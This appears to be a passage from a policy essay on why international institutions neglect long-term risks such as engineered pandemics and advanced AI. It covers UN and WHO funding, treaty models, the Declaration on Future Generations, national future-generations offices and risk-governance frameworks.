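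The WHO (2025) has said that a lack of predictable funding hindered its long-term projects. Late payment of dues makes this worse. WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) reports that slower collection increased the organization's reliance on highly earmarked donations. UNFCCC's *Programme budget for the biennium 2026–2027* similarly reports that auditors found growing dependence on supplementary funding was causing operational difficulties at the UN climate convention's secretariat.

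The WHO keeps a contingency fund that it can spend in the first days of an outbreak. In May 2026 the fund held less than $20 million, against a target of $100 million. An independent oversight committee warned that the WHO risked giving emergency teams a lower priority, as it did after the 2008 recession. This fits Hale's argument that people under pressure from a crisis think less about its causes, which weakens support for the long-term work that might have prevented it.

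To remedy this, member states agreed in 2022 to raise their dues, which the WHO can spend freely, in steps from 16 per cent of the budget in 2020–21 to half of the core budget by 2030–31. They have since approved two rises of 20 per cent each. The Center for Global Development nonetheless says that the share has fallen to 17 per cent. The two rises would have taken a share of 16 per cent to about 23 per cent even if the budget had not shrunk, so the lower figure probably compares dues with all of the WHO's income, or counts only dues that members have paid.

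The UN's regular budget is funded by members' dues, and its recent troubles show the limits of relying on them. At the end of September 2025, members owed $1.87 billion, including $1.5 billion from the United States. The UN had already borrowed all the money in its Working Capital Fund and expected to start on its next reserve in October. After that it would have only surplus cash from closed tribunals, its budget chief told member states (United Nations, 2025). Secretary-General António Guterres warned of a "race to bankruptcy" and cut his request for 2026 from $3.715 billion to $3.238 billion (Global Issues, *UN faces ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget*, 2025). The members then approved about $200 million more than he had requested, without making sure that everyone would pay.

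The financial position had improved a little by autumn 2026. In September, the United States paid $725 million towards the regular budget for the year that had begun in January. Officials who do not know whether a payment of that size will arrive have reason to delay hiring and long contracts until it does, and by then most of the year has gone.

### Secretariats that wait for instructions

A secretariat usually needs a mandate before it can do substantial work on a new danger. To grant one, member states have to agree that the danger deserves attention, and those that doubt it will ask for the evidence that the work was meant to produce. A national minister can order a report without such agreement, but a UN official normally has to wait for the members' next meeting and rely on one of them to raise the subject.

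The WHO is much larger than most treaty secretariats, but its staff do not fully control its priorities either. In May 2026 they asked states to focus on essential mandates and stop using earmarked money to pull the organisation in other directions. In effect, a donor can start new work by paying for it, while a WHO scientist who notices a new threat must first find a donor or a mandate.

Staff cuts reduce what little initiative a secretariat has. By 13 March 2026, 2,507 people had left the WHO, 1,232 of them because it had abolished their posts. Botswana, speaking for 47 African states, asked the WHO to preserve its institutional memory. Raul Thomas, an assistant director-general, complained that people expected the same results from fewer staff. Managers in that position will probably protect the work that member states ask about, at the expense of work on diseases that have not appeared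 yet.

### Rotating people and expiring mandates

Diplomats change posts every few years, and many chairs serve for even less time. If a quarter of the delegates to a treaty left each year, only 24 per cent of the original group would remain after five years. These figures are illustrative, but they fit the high turnover Guthrie reported among officials working on the Biological Weapons Convention. New delegates have to learn the science and rebuild trust with their counterparts, and some reopen questions their predecessors had settled.

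The chair of a multilateral body has short-term incentives, like a politician facing an election. Chairs get credit for a text that delegates adopt during their term, but little for work completed under a successor. They therefore have reason to choose subjects on which delegates are close to agreement, and these rarely include dangers that scientists do not yet understand well.

Expiring mandates do more damage when members decide by consensus. If a working group ends on a fixed date unless everyone agrees to renew it, opponents can end it by blocking the renewal, whereas they would have to win over everyone else to close a group with no end date. Delegates who want the work to continue must also spend part of their limited time negotiating its renewal, as the working group on biological weapons was doing in August 2026.

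There is still a good argument for end dates. A state that would never accept a permanent committee on AI or biological weapons may accept one for four years, and a deadline gives delegates a reason to make their final offers. The main problem is that the work stops when delegates miss the deadline.

### Treaties can bind successors

International bodies can also help governments plan further ahead. A treaty binds a state's later governments, which must keep it, renegotiate it with the other parties, withdraw publicly or be caught breaking it. Permanent staff stay when ministers leave, so they still have the files and remember what each state promised. A government that distrusts its successor, or its own future resolve, can therefore use a treaty to make a commitment that would not survive as domestic law, because the next parliament could repeal it.

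Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, turn this argument into a model of environmental agreements. Each government would like future governments to cut pollution but prefers to postpone the cost while it is in office itself. The bias arises because parties take turns in power, and each values public money more when it controls the spending. Let p be the chance that today's governing party holds power in a future period, Δ the extra value it puts on a dollar when it does, and b a measure of how steeply the cost of cutting pollution rises. The bias is then

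β = 1 − (1 − p)Δ / b,

where 1 means no bias and lower values mean a stronger preference for the present. If p is 0.5 and Δ is 0.8 times b, β is 0.6. Such a government wants its successors to cut pollution by 1/0.6, or about 1.67 times, as much as they will choose to. A treaty whose duties begin in the next period holds them to more, and today's government pays nothing for it yet.

In older models of this kind, no more than three countries join an ambitious treaty, because each would rather let the others do the work. Let s be the harm that a country's pollution does to each other country, divided by the harm it does at home. With present bias, Harstad and Kessler show that the number of members can be as high as

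2 + √(1 + (1 − β²) / s²).

If β is 0.6 and s is 0.1, ten countries will join.

This result assumes that every member complies. Harstad and Kessler then drop this assumption and rely on retaliation, rather than courts or fines, to enforce compliance. If one member cheats, there is some chance that all the others stop cooperating for good. The table applies their two formulas to the values in their example, where s is 0.1, the next period counts for 0.9 as much as this one before any bias, and the chance of retaliation is 0.5.

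| Present bias (β) | Most countries that would join if compliance were certain | Most that would comply under threat of retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 3 | No treaty holds |
| 0.6 | 10 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 12 | No treaty holds |

A moderate bias toward the present makes governments more likely to join a treaty and comply with it, because they value it as a way to constrain their successors and do not want to lose it. A very strong bias makes them more willing to join but unwilling to comply, since the burden of complying is immediate and retaliation comes later. In this example, no treaty can survive if β, which falls as the bias grows stronger, is below about 0.11.

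The model is less encouraging for dangers that cross borders easily. If s is 1, meaning each foreign country suffers as much as the country responsible, and β is still 0.6, the number of countries willing to join falls back to three. An engineered virus or a dangerous AI system released in one country could do a great deal of harm abroad. Present bias would then do little to bring countries into an agreement on restraint. It could help more with hospitals and disease surveillance, which mainly protect the country that pays for them.

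Harstad and Kessler also explain why a treaty can be harder to break than a domestic promise. A government that breaks its predecessor's domestic promise can excuse itself and start again, but if it breaks a treaty, it has to persuade the other members to excuse it.

Some evidence suggests that governments use treaties this way. The Ramsar Convention on wetlands took effect in 1975 with 23 members and now has 172, even though each new member must protect at least one wetland and existing members do not promise more in return. Harstad and Kessler also cite research on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which found that its rules helped American governments make trade commitments they could not have made otherwise. They also note that democracies, where power changes hands more often, are more likely to sign environmental treaties. However, the wish for re-election that Battaglini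 and Harstad described could produce the same pattern.

### When delegation works

Harstad and Kessler's treaties need no staff or budget, but most real treaties do. A later government can therefore stay in a treaty but withhold money from the body that runs it. Many people would like biology or AI to have an institution like the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which checks that states comply with the ban on those weapons. In 2026 its head told members that a quarter of its €83 million annual budget was unpaid, mainly because its largest contributor, the United States, had not paid its full dues, according to Head Topics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因*. The US State Department replied that it took the organisation's mission very seriously.

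Governments can also leave, as the United States and Argentina have both done with the WHO. EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* reports that the WHO's members formally suspended American voting rights for the 2027 assembly over unpaid dues. That is a weak penalty, because the United States had already stayed away from the 2026 assembly.

Delegation lengthens planning horizons when an institution can keep working without new decisions from its members. Hale points to central banks and courts, which he calls "trustee" institutions because they are partly insulated from short-term pressure. A central bank can change interest rates without asking ministers, and normally earns its own income. The UN and WHO secretariats can neither make comparable decisions without member governments nor fund themselves, so their staff may still be in their jobs after a minister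 leaves but have no money to carry out what the minister promised.

Insulation also has drawbacks. Hale accepts that a body created to protect the future would sometimes defend its own interests and resist change, and so could itself cause institutional lag. States therefore have a sound reason to keep control of mandates, but much less reason to make the body's funding uncertain every year, which disrupts even work they all support.

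By the end of September 2026, 141 of the UN's 193 members had paid their regular dues for the year in full, five more than a year earlier, and one state owed more than 90 per cent of the arrears. The arrears seem to reflect the danger of relying on one country for 22 per cent of the budget more than a general failure to think ahead. That country's president also calls the UN wasteful and inefficient, which is a judgement about its value and not in itself short-termism.

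The WHO's plan to raise dues is a fair test of how far states can bind their successors. APAnews' *WHO chief calls for new global health architecture amid crisis* reports Tedros's claim that the recent cuts would have been catastrophic without the first two rises. He has an interest in saying so, but the numbers partly support him. The second rise was worth roughly $180 million over two years, so without it the $420 million gap in May 2026 could have been about $600 million. Still, the WHO was collecting only 70 per cent of its dues, and the 2022 agreement did not make later rises automatic, so member states have to vote on the next one in May 2027.

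## Who speaks for future generations in the United Nations?

Unlike voters, future generations cannot choose their representatives or remove those who let them down. Anyone who speaks for them is a proxy chosen by living people, who also decide how much notice to take of that proxy.

Future people also lack the leverage that states use on one another. They cannot trade concessions, reward a government that protects them, or retaliate against one that does not. In the repeated game described earlier, fear of retaliation keeps a selfish state to its word. If a government saves money today by neglecting a danger that will cause harm in 2090, nobody born in 2080 can withhold anything from it. The World Commission on Environment and Development wrote in 1987 that "future generations do not vote; they have no political or financial power". Hale's phrase "shadow interests" describes the same lack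 of leverage.

A proxy must also decide what future people would want. In the United Nations' *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023), Secretary-General António Guterres concedes that the living cannot presume to know much about this. He proposes asking only whether a decision preserves future people's ability to enjoy human rights and determine their own needs. This test works well against catastrophes, because people in 2100 would need to be alive and reasonably free to pursue almost any life they might want. It helps much less with ordinary trade-offs. One proxy could argue that people in 2100 would want AI developed quickly to advance medicine, another could argue that they would want it slowed down, and nobody could prove either wrong.

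Guterres defines future generations as people not yet born, which excludes today's children. A youth delegate is therefore also a proxy for them, and Guterres argues that young people should not have to bear the burden of speaking for their descendants.

### What Guterres proposed

By January 2023, at least 394 General Assembly resolutions had mentioned future generations, the first in 1961. In 2013, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon suggested a high commissioner or special envoy for future generations, a standing item on the agenda of the UN's main forum on sustainable development, and better coordination between UN agencies. Of these proposals, only the one on coordination made progress.

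Guterres tried again in *Our Common Agenda* (2021), a UN report in which he complained that short-term calculations still dominated policymaking. He proposed a special envoy to represent the people expected to be born over the coming century, a "Futures Laboratory" to help the UN and governments assess the long-term effects of their policies, and a declaration specifying what the living owe to later generations. His most ambitious idea was to give future generations a forum in the Trusteeship Council, a principal UN organ that once supervised territories on their way to independence. IISD notes that the council has been suspended since 1994.

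The Trusteeship Council idea failed first. It would probably have required an amendment to the UN Charter, which any of the Security Council's five permanent members can block. By March 2023 Guterres had dropped the idea because member states did not like it. He recommended a new commission under the General Assembly, which would have debated and shared experience but made no decisions. He warned that anything less than a standing forum risked more strong rhetoric without the practical means to act on it.

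He also wanted states to recognise a duty to protect future people from foreseeable harm, to commit to the continued existence of humanity, and to welcome regular reports on global risks. The Dutch and Jamaican ambassadors who ran the negotiations circulated the first draft of the declaration in March 2024, and it included none of these proposals. The passages most relevant to engineered pandemics and advanced AI had been dropped before governments began negotiating the text.

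### What the negotiators softened

The United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) would have had states guarantee the "rights of future generations to thrive". By the end of May, the *REV1 Declaration on Future Generations* had changed "rights" to "ability". By July, the *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations* had changed it again to "opportunity", and this word survived. An opportunity implies much less than a right, which means that somebody today owes future people something and may have to answer for withholding it.

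The promises about institutions shrank in August, in the United Nations' *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations*.

| | March and May drafts | July draft | August draft and final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special envoy | "Encourage" the Secretary-General to appoint one | "Request" him to appoint one | "Take note of" his proposal |
| Meetings | An annual forum or high-level meeting, with a review every five years | A high-level review every five years | One review, in the Assembly's 2028–29 session |
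| Assembly agenda | A regular item | A periodic item | No item |
| Reports | Annual | Periodic | One, for the 2028–29 meeting |

The ambassadors had joined the earlier options with "and/or", so states had not agreed to any of them. Still, the wording on the envoy had been getting firmer until the last weeks of negotiations, moving from encouragement to a request.

On 13 August the ambassadors put the draft declaration under a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a delegation objects by a deadline. Several delegations and one group of states objected. *Declaration on Future Generations* (Surasky, 2024) describes the ambassadors' next draft, of 9 September. One delegation was still unhappy with two paragraphs and another with two more. Surasky thought consensus looked distant and expected a weak declaration. The September draft included a promise to work towards a world free of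 nuclear weapons, but the version that leaders adopted two weeks later does not mention nuclear weapons.

Leaders adopted the declaration on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a list of 56 actions on subjects from development finance to peacekeeping. Another annex, the Global Digital Compact, led to the UN's new bodies on AI. The agenda in the United Nations' *3rd plenary meeting* (2024) lists a draft amendment, which Russia had proposed to stress that the UN should not interfere in states' domestic affairs. The Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it, so Russia could not delay the package.

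### What states promised

In the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), governments pledge to "implement, institutionalize and monitor" thirteen commitments, ranging from peace and gender equality to migration and schooling. They accept a responsibility "towards safeguarding the needs and interests of future generations". They also promise to "mitigate the associated risks" of existing, new and emerging technologies through effective and inclusive governance, but the declaration does not mention AI or biotechnology.

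The UN's Declaration on Future Generations does not bind states. It is part of a General Assembly resolution, so no state ratifies it and no court enforces it. No person or office can bring a complaint on behalf of future people.

Governments will review their own performance at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly's eighty-third session, using a report from the Secretary-General. They will review the whole Pact at the start of that session, in September 2028, according to the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024). They have not committed to any later review.

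### The envoy on hold

In October 2024 Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, told a conference in Hamburg that Guterres intended to appoint the envoy "in the coming weeks". The Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024) discussed candidates in November and cited the announcement as a sign that the UN was moving fast.

Guterres has still not appointed anyone, according to Tilbury's *Future Generations in Global Governance* (August 2026). She reports that the member states' budget committee declined to fund the post in June 2025 and that the proposed 2026 budget left it out. UN officials nevertheless finished the terms of reference by July 2025. The official tracker, the United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)*, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's finances and UN80, Guterres's programme of reforms and cuts. His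 term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will probably make the decision, and may have other priorities.

The refusal to fund a small office for future generations doesn't prove that states were being short-termist, even though they had promised to think about the future. They had only taken note of the proposal for an envoy, which did not commit them to supporting it. They were also cutting existing posts at the time, and a government could sincerely care about people living in 2100 and still doubt that one more adviser in New York would help them. United Nations University, the UN's research arm, argues that the cuts make an envoy more useful, because somebody should ask which savings will lead to higher costs later. It cites disaster response, where the UN might save a fifth of its spending today while the long-term cost of disasters rises into the trillions of dollars.

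Some routine work has continued. Guterres's office has been setting up a network of officials across the UN responsible for future generations, and planned the network's first meeting for early 2026. Jamaica and the Netherlands have formed a group of supportive governments to press for implementation. On 14 July 2026 the Assembly's president held an informal meeting to review progress on the Pact. Tilbury thinks this kind of work may matter as much as the envoy, though she cites no decision that it has changed.

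Tilbury contrasts the UN with the European Commission, which adopted a strategy on fairness between generations in March 2026, under a named commissioner. The Commission plans an index of inequality across generations and a progress report in early 2028. Tilbury is not a neutral judge, since she was Gibraltar's commissioner for future generations and advises the Commission on education. Her comparison is also a little unfair to the UN, because the Commission could adopt a strategy itself, while Guterres needed member states to pay for a new post. Nobody can yet measure the strategy's effect on policy.

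### National bodies that have been tried

Several countries have already given somebody the job of speaking or planning for future generations. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 under a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could demand information from public bodies and give an opinion on bills in most fields except defence and foreign affairs. He could also ask for time to prepare an opinion, which in practice let him delay bills and gave a government in a hurry reason to bargain with him. Supporters credit the commission with helping to prepare the clean-air law that the Knesset passed in 2008. Shoham's term had ended in 2006, and the Knesset did not replace him, as some members had come to resent the commission's interference and cost.

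Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp as its first ombudsman for future generations in 2008. He could investigate complaints about the environment, obtain official documents, intervene in court cases and call for harmful activities to stop. His office opposed a straw-burning power station planned near the Tokaj vineyards, a World Heritage site, and the developers never built it. In 2012, under a new constitution, Hungary merged its separate ombudsmen into a single office. A deputy ombudsman now speaks for future generations but has weaker independent powers.

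Finland's Committee for the Future consists of seventeen members of parliament. It began as a temporary body in 1993 and became permanent in 2000. It rarely handles legislation and cannot block anything. Its clearest effect is on the government's routine. In each electoral term, ministers present a report on the long-term future and the committee prepares parliament's reply, so ministers have to defend a view of the coming decades to politicians who can question them.

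Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 created a commissioner who advises public bodies and reviews how they take account of the long term. A public body can reject the commissioner's recommendations, but it has to publish its reasons. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway around Newport that would have cost about £1.4 billion, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, cited the cost and the damage to the environment, so it is hard to know how much her opposition influenced the decision.

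The offices in Israel and Hungary could obstruct a government's plans, and both lost their position within about five years. The Finnish committee and the Welsh commissioner can only question and advise, and they have lasted longer. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and Hungary merged its other ombudsmen at the same time, so the government may not have been singling out the one for future generations. But the pattern makes political sense, because people alive today can abolish an office that works against their interests, and the future people it represents cannot object.

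These bodies provide little evidence of how a representative for future generations would handle AI or biological weapons. Shoham had no authority over defence, Fülöp worked mainly on the environment, and the Welsh government does not control defence or foreign policy. A UN envoy would have had to address subjects that most national bodies do not cover, without the power even to delay a decision.

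### Objections

One objection is that a proxy for future generations is accountable to nobody. A trustee who manages money for a child may have to explain the accounts when the child grows up, but a proxy for people born in 2100 will never have to answer to them. An official who disagrees with the voters could use future people as a respectable excuse for overruling the electorate.

Guterres proposed giving the envoy no power over decisions. The envoy would have advised and advocated, and might have reported to the General Assembly every year. This removes most of the danger, but also much of the envoy's purpose. The charity adviser Founders Pledge argues in its *Longtermist institutional reform report* that giving future generations political power would create incentives for policymakers to consider them. An adviser whom governments can ignore creates hardly any such incentives. The Welsh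 duty to publish reasons is a sensible compromise, because it makes ignoring the commissioner politically harder and leaves the decision with elected politicians.

Poorer states worry instead that claims on behalf of the future will displace the needs of people who are hungry now. The Blavatnik School of Government, in a brief supporting the declaration, acknowledged that extreme poverty and lack of access to energy, food and education threaten to overwhelm even medium-term plans. When governments asked Guterres how to balance present and future needs, he replied that there was no trade-off.

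That is wrong as a general claim. A health ministry cannot spend the same dollar on treating malaria this year and on monitoring for engineered viruses that may never appear. He has a stronger case when he points out that most future people will be born in countries that are now poor or middle-income, so clinics and schools there serve both groups.

Poorer countries' concerns reached the text in the August draft, which added the right to development, the particular difficulties of African and other vulnerable countries, and the principle that states have different responsibilities for climate change. The same draft weakened the language on the envoy, so that states only took note of the proposal. The drafts do not show whether governments traded one change for the other.

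Some philosophers question whether governments need to appeal to the interests of future generations at all. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the lives of present citizens, already justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes. Founders Pledge quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe this century. If such a catastrophe killed all 8.2 billion people alive today, and the risk were spread evenly over a hundred years, the expected toll would be about 2.7 million deaths a year. If Ord's estimate were a hundred times too high, the toll would still be about 27,000 deaths a year.

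This argument fits the evidence on disasters. American voters did not reward flood and earthquake protection, even though many of them would have benefited from it, so governments can neglect prevention even when the people at risk can vote. An envoy for future generations would not solve that problem. Still, a government that counts future people should spend more on protection than one that counts only the living. Counting them matters most for harms that build up slowly and for catastrophes from which humanity could not recover.

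Such offices could also be useful without representing future generations or claiming to know what they want. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, describe commissioners for future generations as "institutional nudges", intended to counter people's tendency to misjudge unlikely but severe dangers. They interviewed sixteen people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, civil society and business. The interviewees widely doubted that existing arrangements could cope with a global catastrophe, and several said that governments act only after a disaster. An official whose job is to ask about severe risks beforehand could help such governments, but would need some expertise in the technology and enough standing that ministers had to answer in public.

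## Why is it hard to regulate a technology before its risks are proven?

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that governments can easily change a technology while it is new, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the harm is obvious, firms and their customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in petrol. Carmakers had designed engines for leaded fuel and refiners had built plants to make it, so removing the lead meant altering both industries at once.

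Asbestos became entrenched in a similar way, according to *Risk Governance Deficits* (2009), a report by the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), an independent non-profit in Switzerland. British records of asbestos harming health go back to 1898. The government introduced dust controls in 1931 but enforced them only partly, because it worried about the industry's finances. It did not ban asbestos completely until 1999. The cancers it causes appear 10 to 50 years after exposure, so officials could see the jobs and tax revenue long before they could count the deaths. Asbestos only partly fits Collingridge's dilemma, though, because officials had warnings for most of the century, and the IRGC blames the delay on their short-term outlook.

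The pacing problem is the widening gap between a technology and the rules for it when the technology changes faster. Gary Marchant, an American law professor, gave two reasons for it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). Legislators wrote many laws as if technology would stay roughly the same, and the legislatures, regulators and courts that could update those laws have become slower. Hale's institutional lag is a similar idea. Rapid change makes Collingridge's dilemma worse, because evidence about one version of a technology may not apply to the next. But the dilemma also arises with technologies that change slowly, such as asbestos, which hardly changed in a century.

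### From a warning to a decision

*Coping with Complexity, Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Risk Governance* (Renn, Klinke and van Asselt, 2011) describes governance as the many actors and processes that lead to "collectively binding decisions". The IRGC's framework for governing risks is a method for getting from a first warning to such a decision. The revised version (IRGC, 2017) divides the work into pre-assessment, appraisal, evaluation and management, with communication throughout.

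Suppose scientists report that a new technique makes it easier to alter viruses. In pre-assessment, officials decide what kind of problem this is, such as one of laboratory safety, weapons or trade. Their choice affects who takes part and which existing laws apply. They also decide how far ahead to look.

During appraisal, natural scientists estimate what harm the technique could do, who might be exposed and how vulnerable those people are. Social scientists study what the public and the affected industries fear or hope for. The framework formally includes these concerns because they influence how people behave towards a risk, even when they are based on a misunderstanding.

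Evaluating a risk involves judging values as well as facts. A risk is acceptable if it needs no further measures, tolerable if its benefits make it worth taking once measures have reduced it, and intolerable if no measures would reduce it enough. Countries can reach different conclusions from the same science. In 2017 France, Germany, Canada and Australia banned gene editing in human embryos, while Britain's regulator had already approved research on embryos in their first seven days.

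Managing a risk means choosing measures, carrying them out, checking whether they work and revising them. IRGC wants different people to appraise and manage a risk, so that the managers' interests do not bias the appraisal.

Britain's response to mad cow disease (BSE) shows why. When the disease appeared in 1986, the agriculture ministry was responsible for both promoting farming and keeping food safe. Expert groups concluded that BSE was unlikely to harm people but could not rule it out, and the authorities repeatedly assured the public that British beef was safe. Out of concern for the industry, the government delayed a ban on certain cattle feed by five weeks and was very lax in enforcing another ban on using risky offal in human food. BSE had cost the government about £4.4 billion by 2001, and 165 people had died of the human form of the disease by September 2009.

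The BSE case illustrates several of the 23 common failings, or "deficits", that IRGC lists. Ten concern understanding a risk, such as missing an early warning or misrepresenting what is known. The other thirteen concern managing it. They include failing to enforce decisions, dividing responsibility so that nobody is in charge of the whole problem, and being unable to match the timescale of a risk to the incentives of decision-makers. IRGC calls the neglect of long-term risks in favour of daily needs "arguably the most pervasive deficit".

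That judgement comes from case studies that the IRGC chose to illustrate failures. The IRGC did not count how often each deficit occurred or compare the failures with a sample of successes. Its list of deficits also includes overreacting to a warning, so a government that declines to act early is not always making a mistake.

Governments sometimes manage a risk better after it has already caused harm. Regulators ignored signs that North Sea herring were running out, and the fishery collapsed in 1975. When the signs returned in 1995, regulators quickly imposed quotas, and by 2003 the stock had recovered without a closure. They had learned from the collapse how herring stocks behave, and fishermen had learned what a closure would cost them. Governments cannot plan to learn about engineered pandemics this way, because the first one might kill millions of people.

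### When more research does not settle the argument

Renn distinguishes between complex, uncertain and ambiguous risks. A risk is complex if its causes are hard to trace, as in an electricity grid where one failure sets off others. It is uncertain if scientists lack the data to say how likely or severe the harm is. It is ambiguous if people who have seen the same evidence disagree about what it means or how much it matters. *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks*, which sets out this scheme, rates passive smoking as low in complexity and uncertainty but high in ambiguity. Nuclear energy is complex and ambiguous, with relatively little uncertainty.

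Each difficulty calls for a different response. For a simple risk, such as a car accident, a regulator can pass a routine rule like compulsory seat belts. For a complex risk, IRGC recommends relying on expert models and building in safety margins. For an uncertain risk, it recommends precaution, which includes avoiding irreversible steps, and resilience, the ability to keep working or recover after a surprise. An ambiguous risk calls for discussion among everyone with a stake in the outcome.

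Engineered viruses and advanced AI combine all three difficulties. Governments lack a record of past disasters and disagree about what the available facts mean. One government may see a neighbour's biodefence laboratory as a sensible precaution, while another sees a weapons programme. More research can reduce uncertainty, but *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks* points out that it does not necessarily reduce ambiguity. Governments that promise to act once the science is settled may therefore find that they still disagree.

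IRGC warns that the recommended discussion can end in indecision if it includes too many people. In a national consultation, a minister can still decide after hearing everyone, but under a consensus rule, any state in the discussion can block the decision. Multilateral institutions are therefore likely to have the most trouble with the risks for which the framework recommends the widest participation.

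### Steps that need authority

Some parts of the framework need only competent experts, but others need the power to make decisions, which international bodies often lack.

| Step | What it needs | What an international body usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-assessment | Permission to examine the subject | A mandate, if its members have agreed on one |
| Appraisal | Experts and data | Experts, plus whatever data states and companies choose to share |
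| Evaluation | Somebody entitled to judge whether a risk is tolerable | Member states that must reach agreement, often by consensus |
| Management | Power to impose measures, check compliance and pay for both | Recommendations that national governments may or may not carry out |
| Communication | A credible public voice | Reports, meetings and public statements |

There are exceptions. For example, the WHO's Director-General can declare an international health emergency without a member vote, although the recommendations that follow do not bind member states.

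Appraising a technology's risks depends partly on having the authority to manage them. A national drug regulator can refuse to license a medicine until the manufacturer supplies trial results, whereas an international panel of scientists can only request evidence. Without that authority, the panel has less evidence to appraise, and states that want more proof before they grant it any authority may find that nobody can collect that proof.

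A regulator that controls the supply of a product can restrict its use without banning it, as happened with clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia. In 1975 reports from Finland showed that 16 of 2,260 patients had developed a dangerous shortage of white blood cells, and eight of them had died. The manufacturer withdrew the drug. Psychiatrists pressed for its return because it worked on patients whom other medicines did not help, and after new trials regulators allowed it back on condition that patients had regular blood tests. No international body has comparable control over AI models or biological equipment.

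IRGC's *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* (2015) assume a clear chain of command. Their five steps are to scan for threats, develop scenarios, choose a strategy, implement it and review it. A "conductor" coordinates the work, but senior decision-makers choose which threats to pursue and what to spend on them. They can tackle the causes of the risk, take precautions, reduce vulnerability, change how much risk they are willing to bear, use ordinary risk management or do nothing.

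A company has a board that can make this choice. A UN secretariat could act as the conductor and complete the first two steps, but its senior decision-makers are the member governments, which would have to agree on the third step and carry out most of the fourth. In its earlier work, IRGC expects divided responsibility to be common internationally because states are sovereign while risks cross borders. It adds that the organisations states create to manage such risks have some of the same deficits as national ones.

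### Acting now or waiting for proof

The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting for proof that may come too late to use. The UN's scientific panel on AI has also described this dilemma.

Suppose a technology has a 10 per cent chance of causing a harm of 100, so the expected harm is 10. A measure costing 4 would halve the harm. If a government acts now, it pays 4 and still faces an expected harm of 5, for a total of 9.

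If the government waits and proof comes in time, it pays for the measure only when the danger is real. It then has a 10 per cent chance of paying 4 and suffering a harm of 50, and a 90 per cent chance of paying nothing, so its expected cost is 0.1 × 54 = 5.4. If proof does not come in time, it takes no action and its expected cost is 10. Let q be the chance that proof comes in time. Waiting then costs

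5.4q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 4.6q,

which is less than 9 only if q is more than 1/4.6, or about 22 per cent.

More generally, let p be the chance of harm, H its size, c the cost of the measure and r the share of the harm that it prevents. Waiting is better when

q > (prH − c) / (p(rH − c)).

The numerator is what the government gains by acting now instead of never, which is 1 here. The denominator is what it gains if it waits and proof comes in time, which is 4.6 here. If the numerator is negative, the government should not act without proof, however unlikely proof is.

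The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Waiting is better if the chance of timely proof is above |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 22% |
| The chance of harm is 5%, not 10% | Any level |
| The chance of harm is 20% | 65% |
| The measure costs 6, not 4 | Any level |
| The measure costs 2 | 63% |
| Late action costs 8 and prevents only a quarter of the harm | 59% |
| The government can stop the measure after a year, at a cost of 1, if the technology proves harmless | 53% |

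People who oppose early regulation usually dispute the chance of harm and the cost of the measure. They can argue that 10 per cent is a guess and that a cost of 4 leaves out medicines or other benefits that regulation would delay. A small change in either estimate is enough to support their case, because acting without proof is worse than never acting if the chance of harm is below 8 per cent or the cost is above 5.

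Supporters of early regulation can reply that the harm may be much larger than 100, and that expected harm depends as much on the size of the harm as on its probability. They can also doubt that proof will come in time, since the first conclusive evidence of a dangerous engineered virus might be an epidemic. Finally, they can cite Collingridge, who would expect a late measure to cost more and achieve less. With the table's figures for late action, waiting is justified only if the chance of timely proof is at least 59 per cent, even though the danger is no greater than before.

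A leader with a short political horizon can make the same choice as one who sincerely doubts the risk. Suppose the harm would occur in the next four-year term, with no proof beforehand. The patient state in the earlier example gives results in that term a weight of 0.81, so it values the benefit of acting now at 5 × 0.81, or about 4.1, slightly more than the cost of 4. The insecure leader uses a weight of 0.49, values the same benefit at only about 2.4, and waits. A patient leader who put the chance of harm at 5 per cent would also wait.

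Economists have had a similar argument about climate change. According to IRGC, critics of the British government's 2006 Stern Review, including William Nordhaus, objected that it could justify heavy early spending only by giving the distant future almost as much weight as the present. If the harm of 100 were fifty years away, a discount rate of 3 per cent would reduce it to about 23, and a rate of 0.1 per cent to about 95. The measure in the example is not worth taking without proof at the higher rate, but at the lower rate it is, unless the chance of proof arriving in time is more than about 17 per cent. A government that openly uses the higher rate is not short-termist by its own standards, although future generations might wish it had chosen a lower one.

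The last row of the table suggests a partial solution. Acting too early is less damaging for a government that can end a measure once the technology proves harmless. IRGC recommends "planned adaptive regulation", in which a rule comes with a revision date, monitoring of its effects and funding for research to inform the revision. American air-quality standards and some European drug licences work this way, but IRGC says the approach is still rare. It is also harder to use in a treaty, because the parties may have to negotiate and ratify the revision, whereas regulators can revise their own rule on the planned date.

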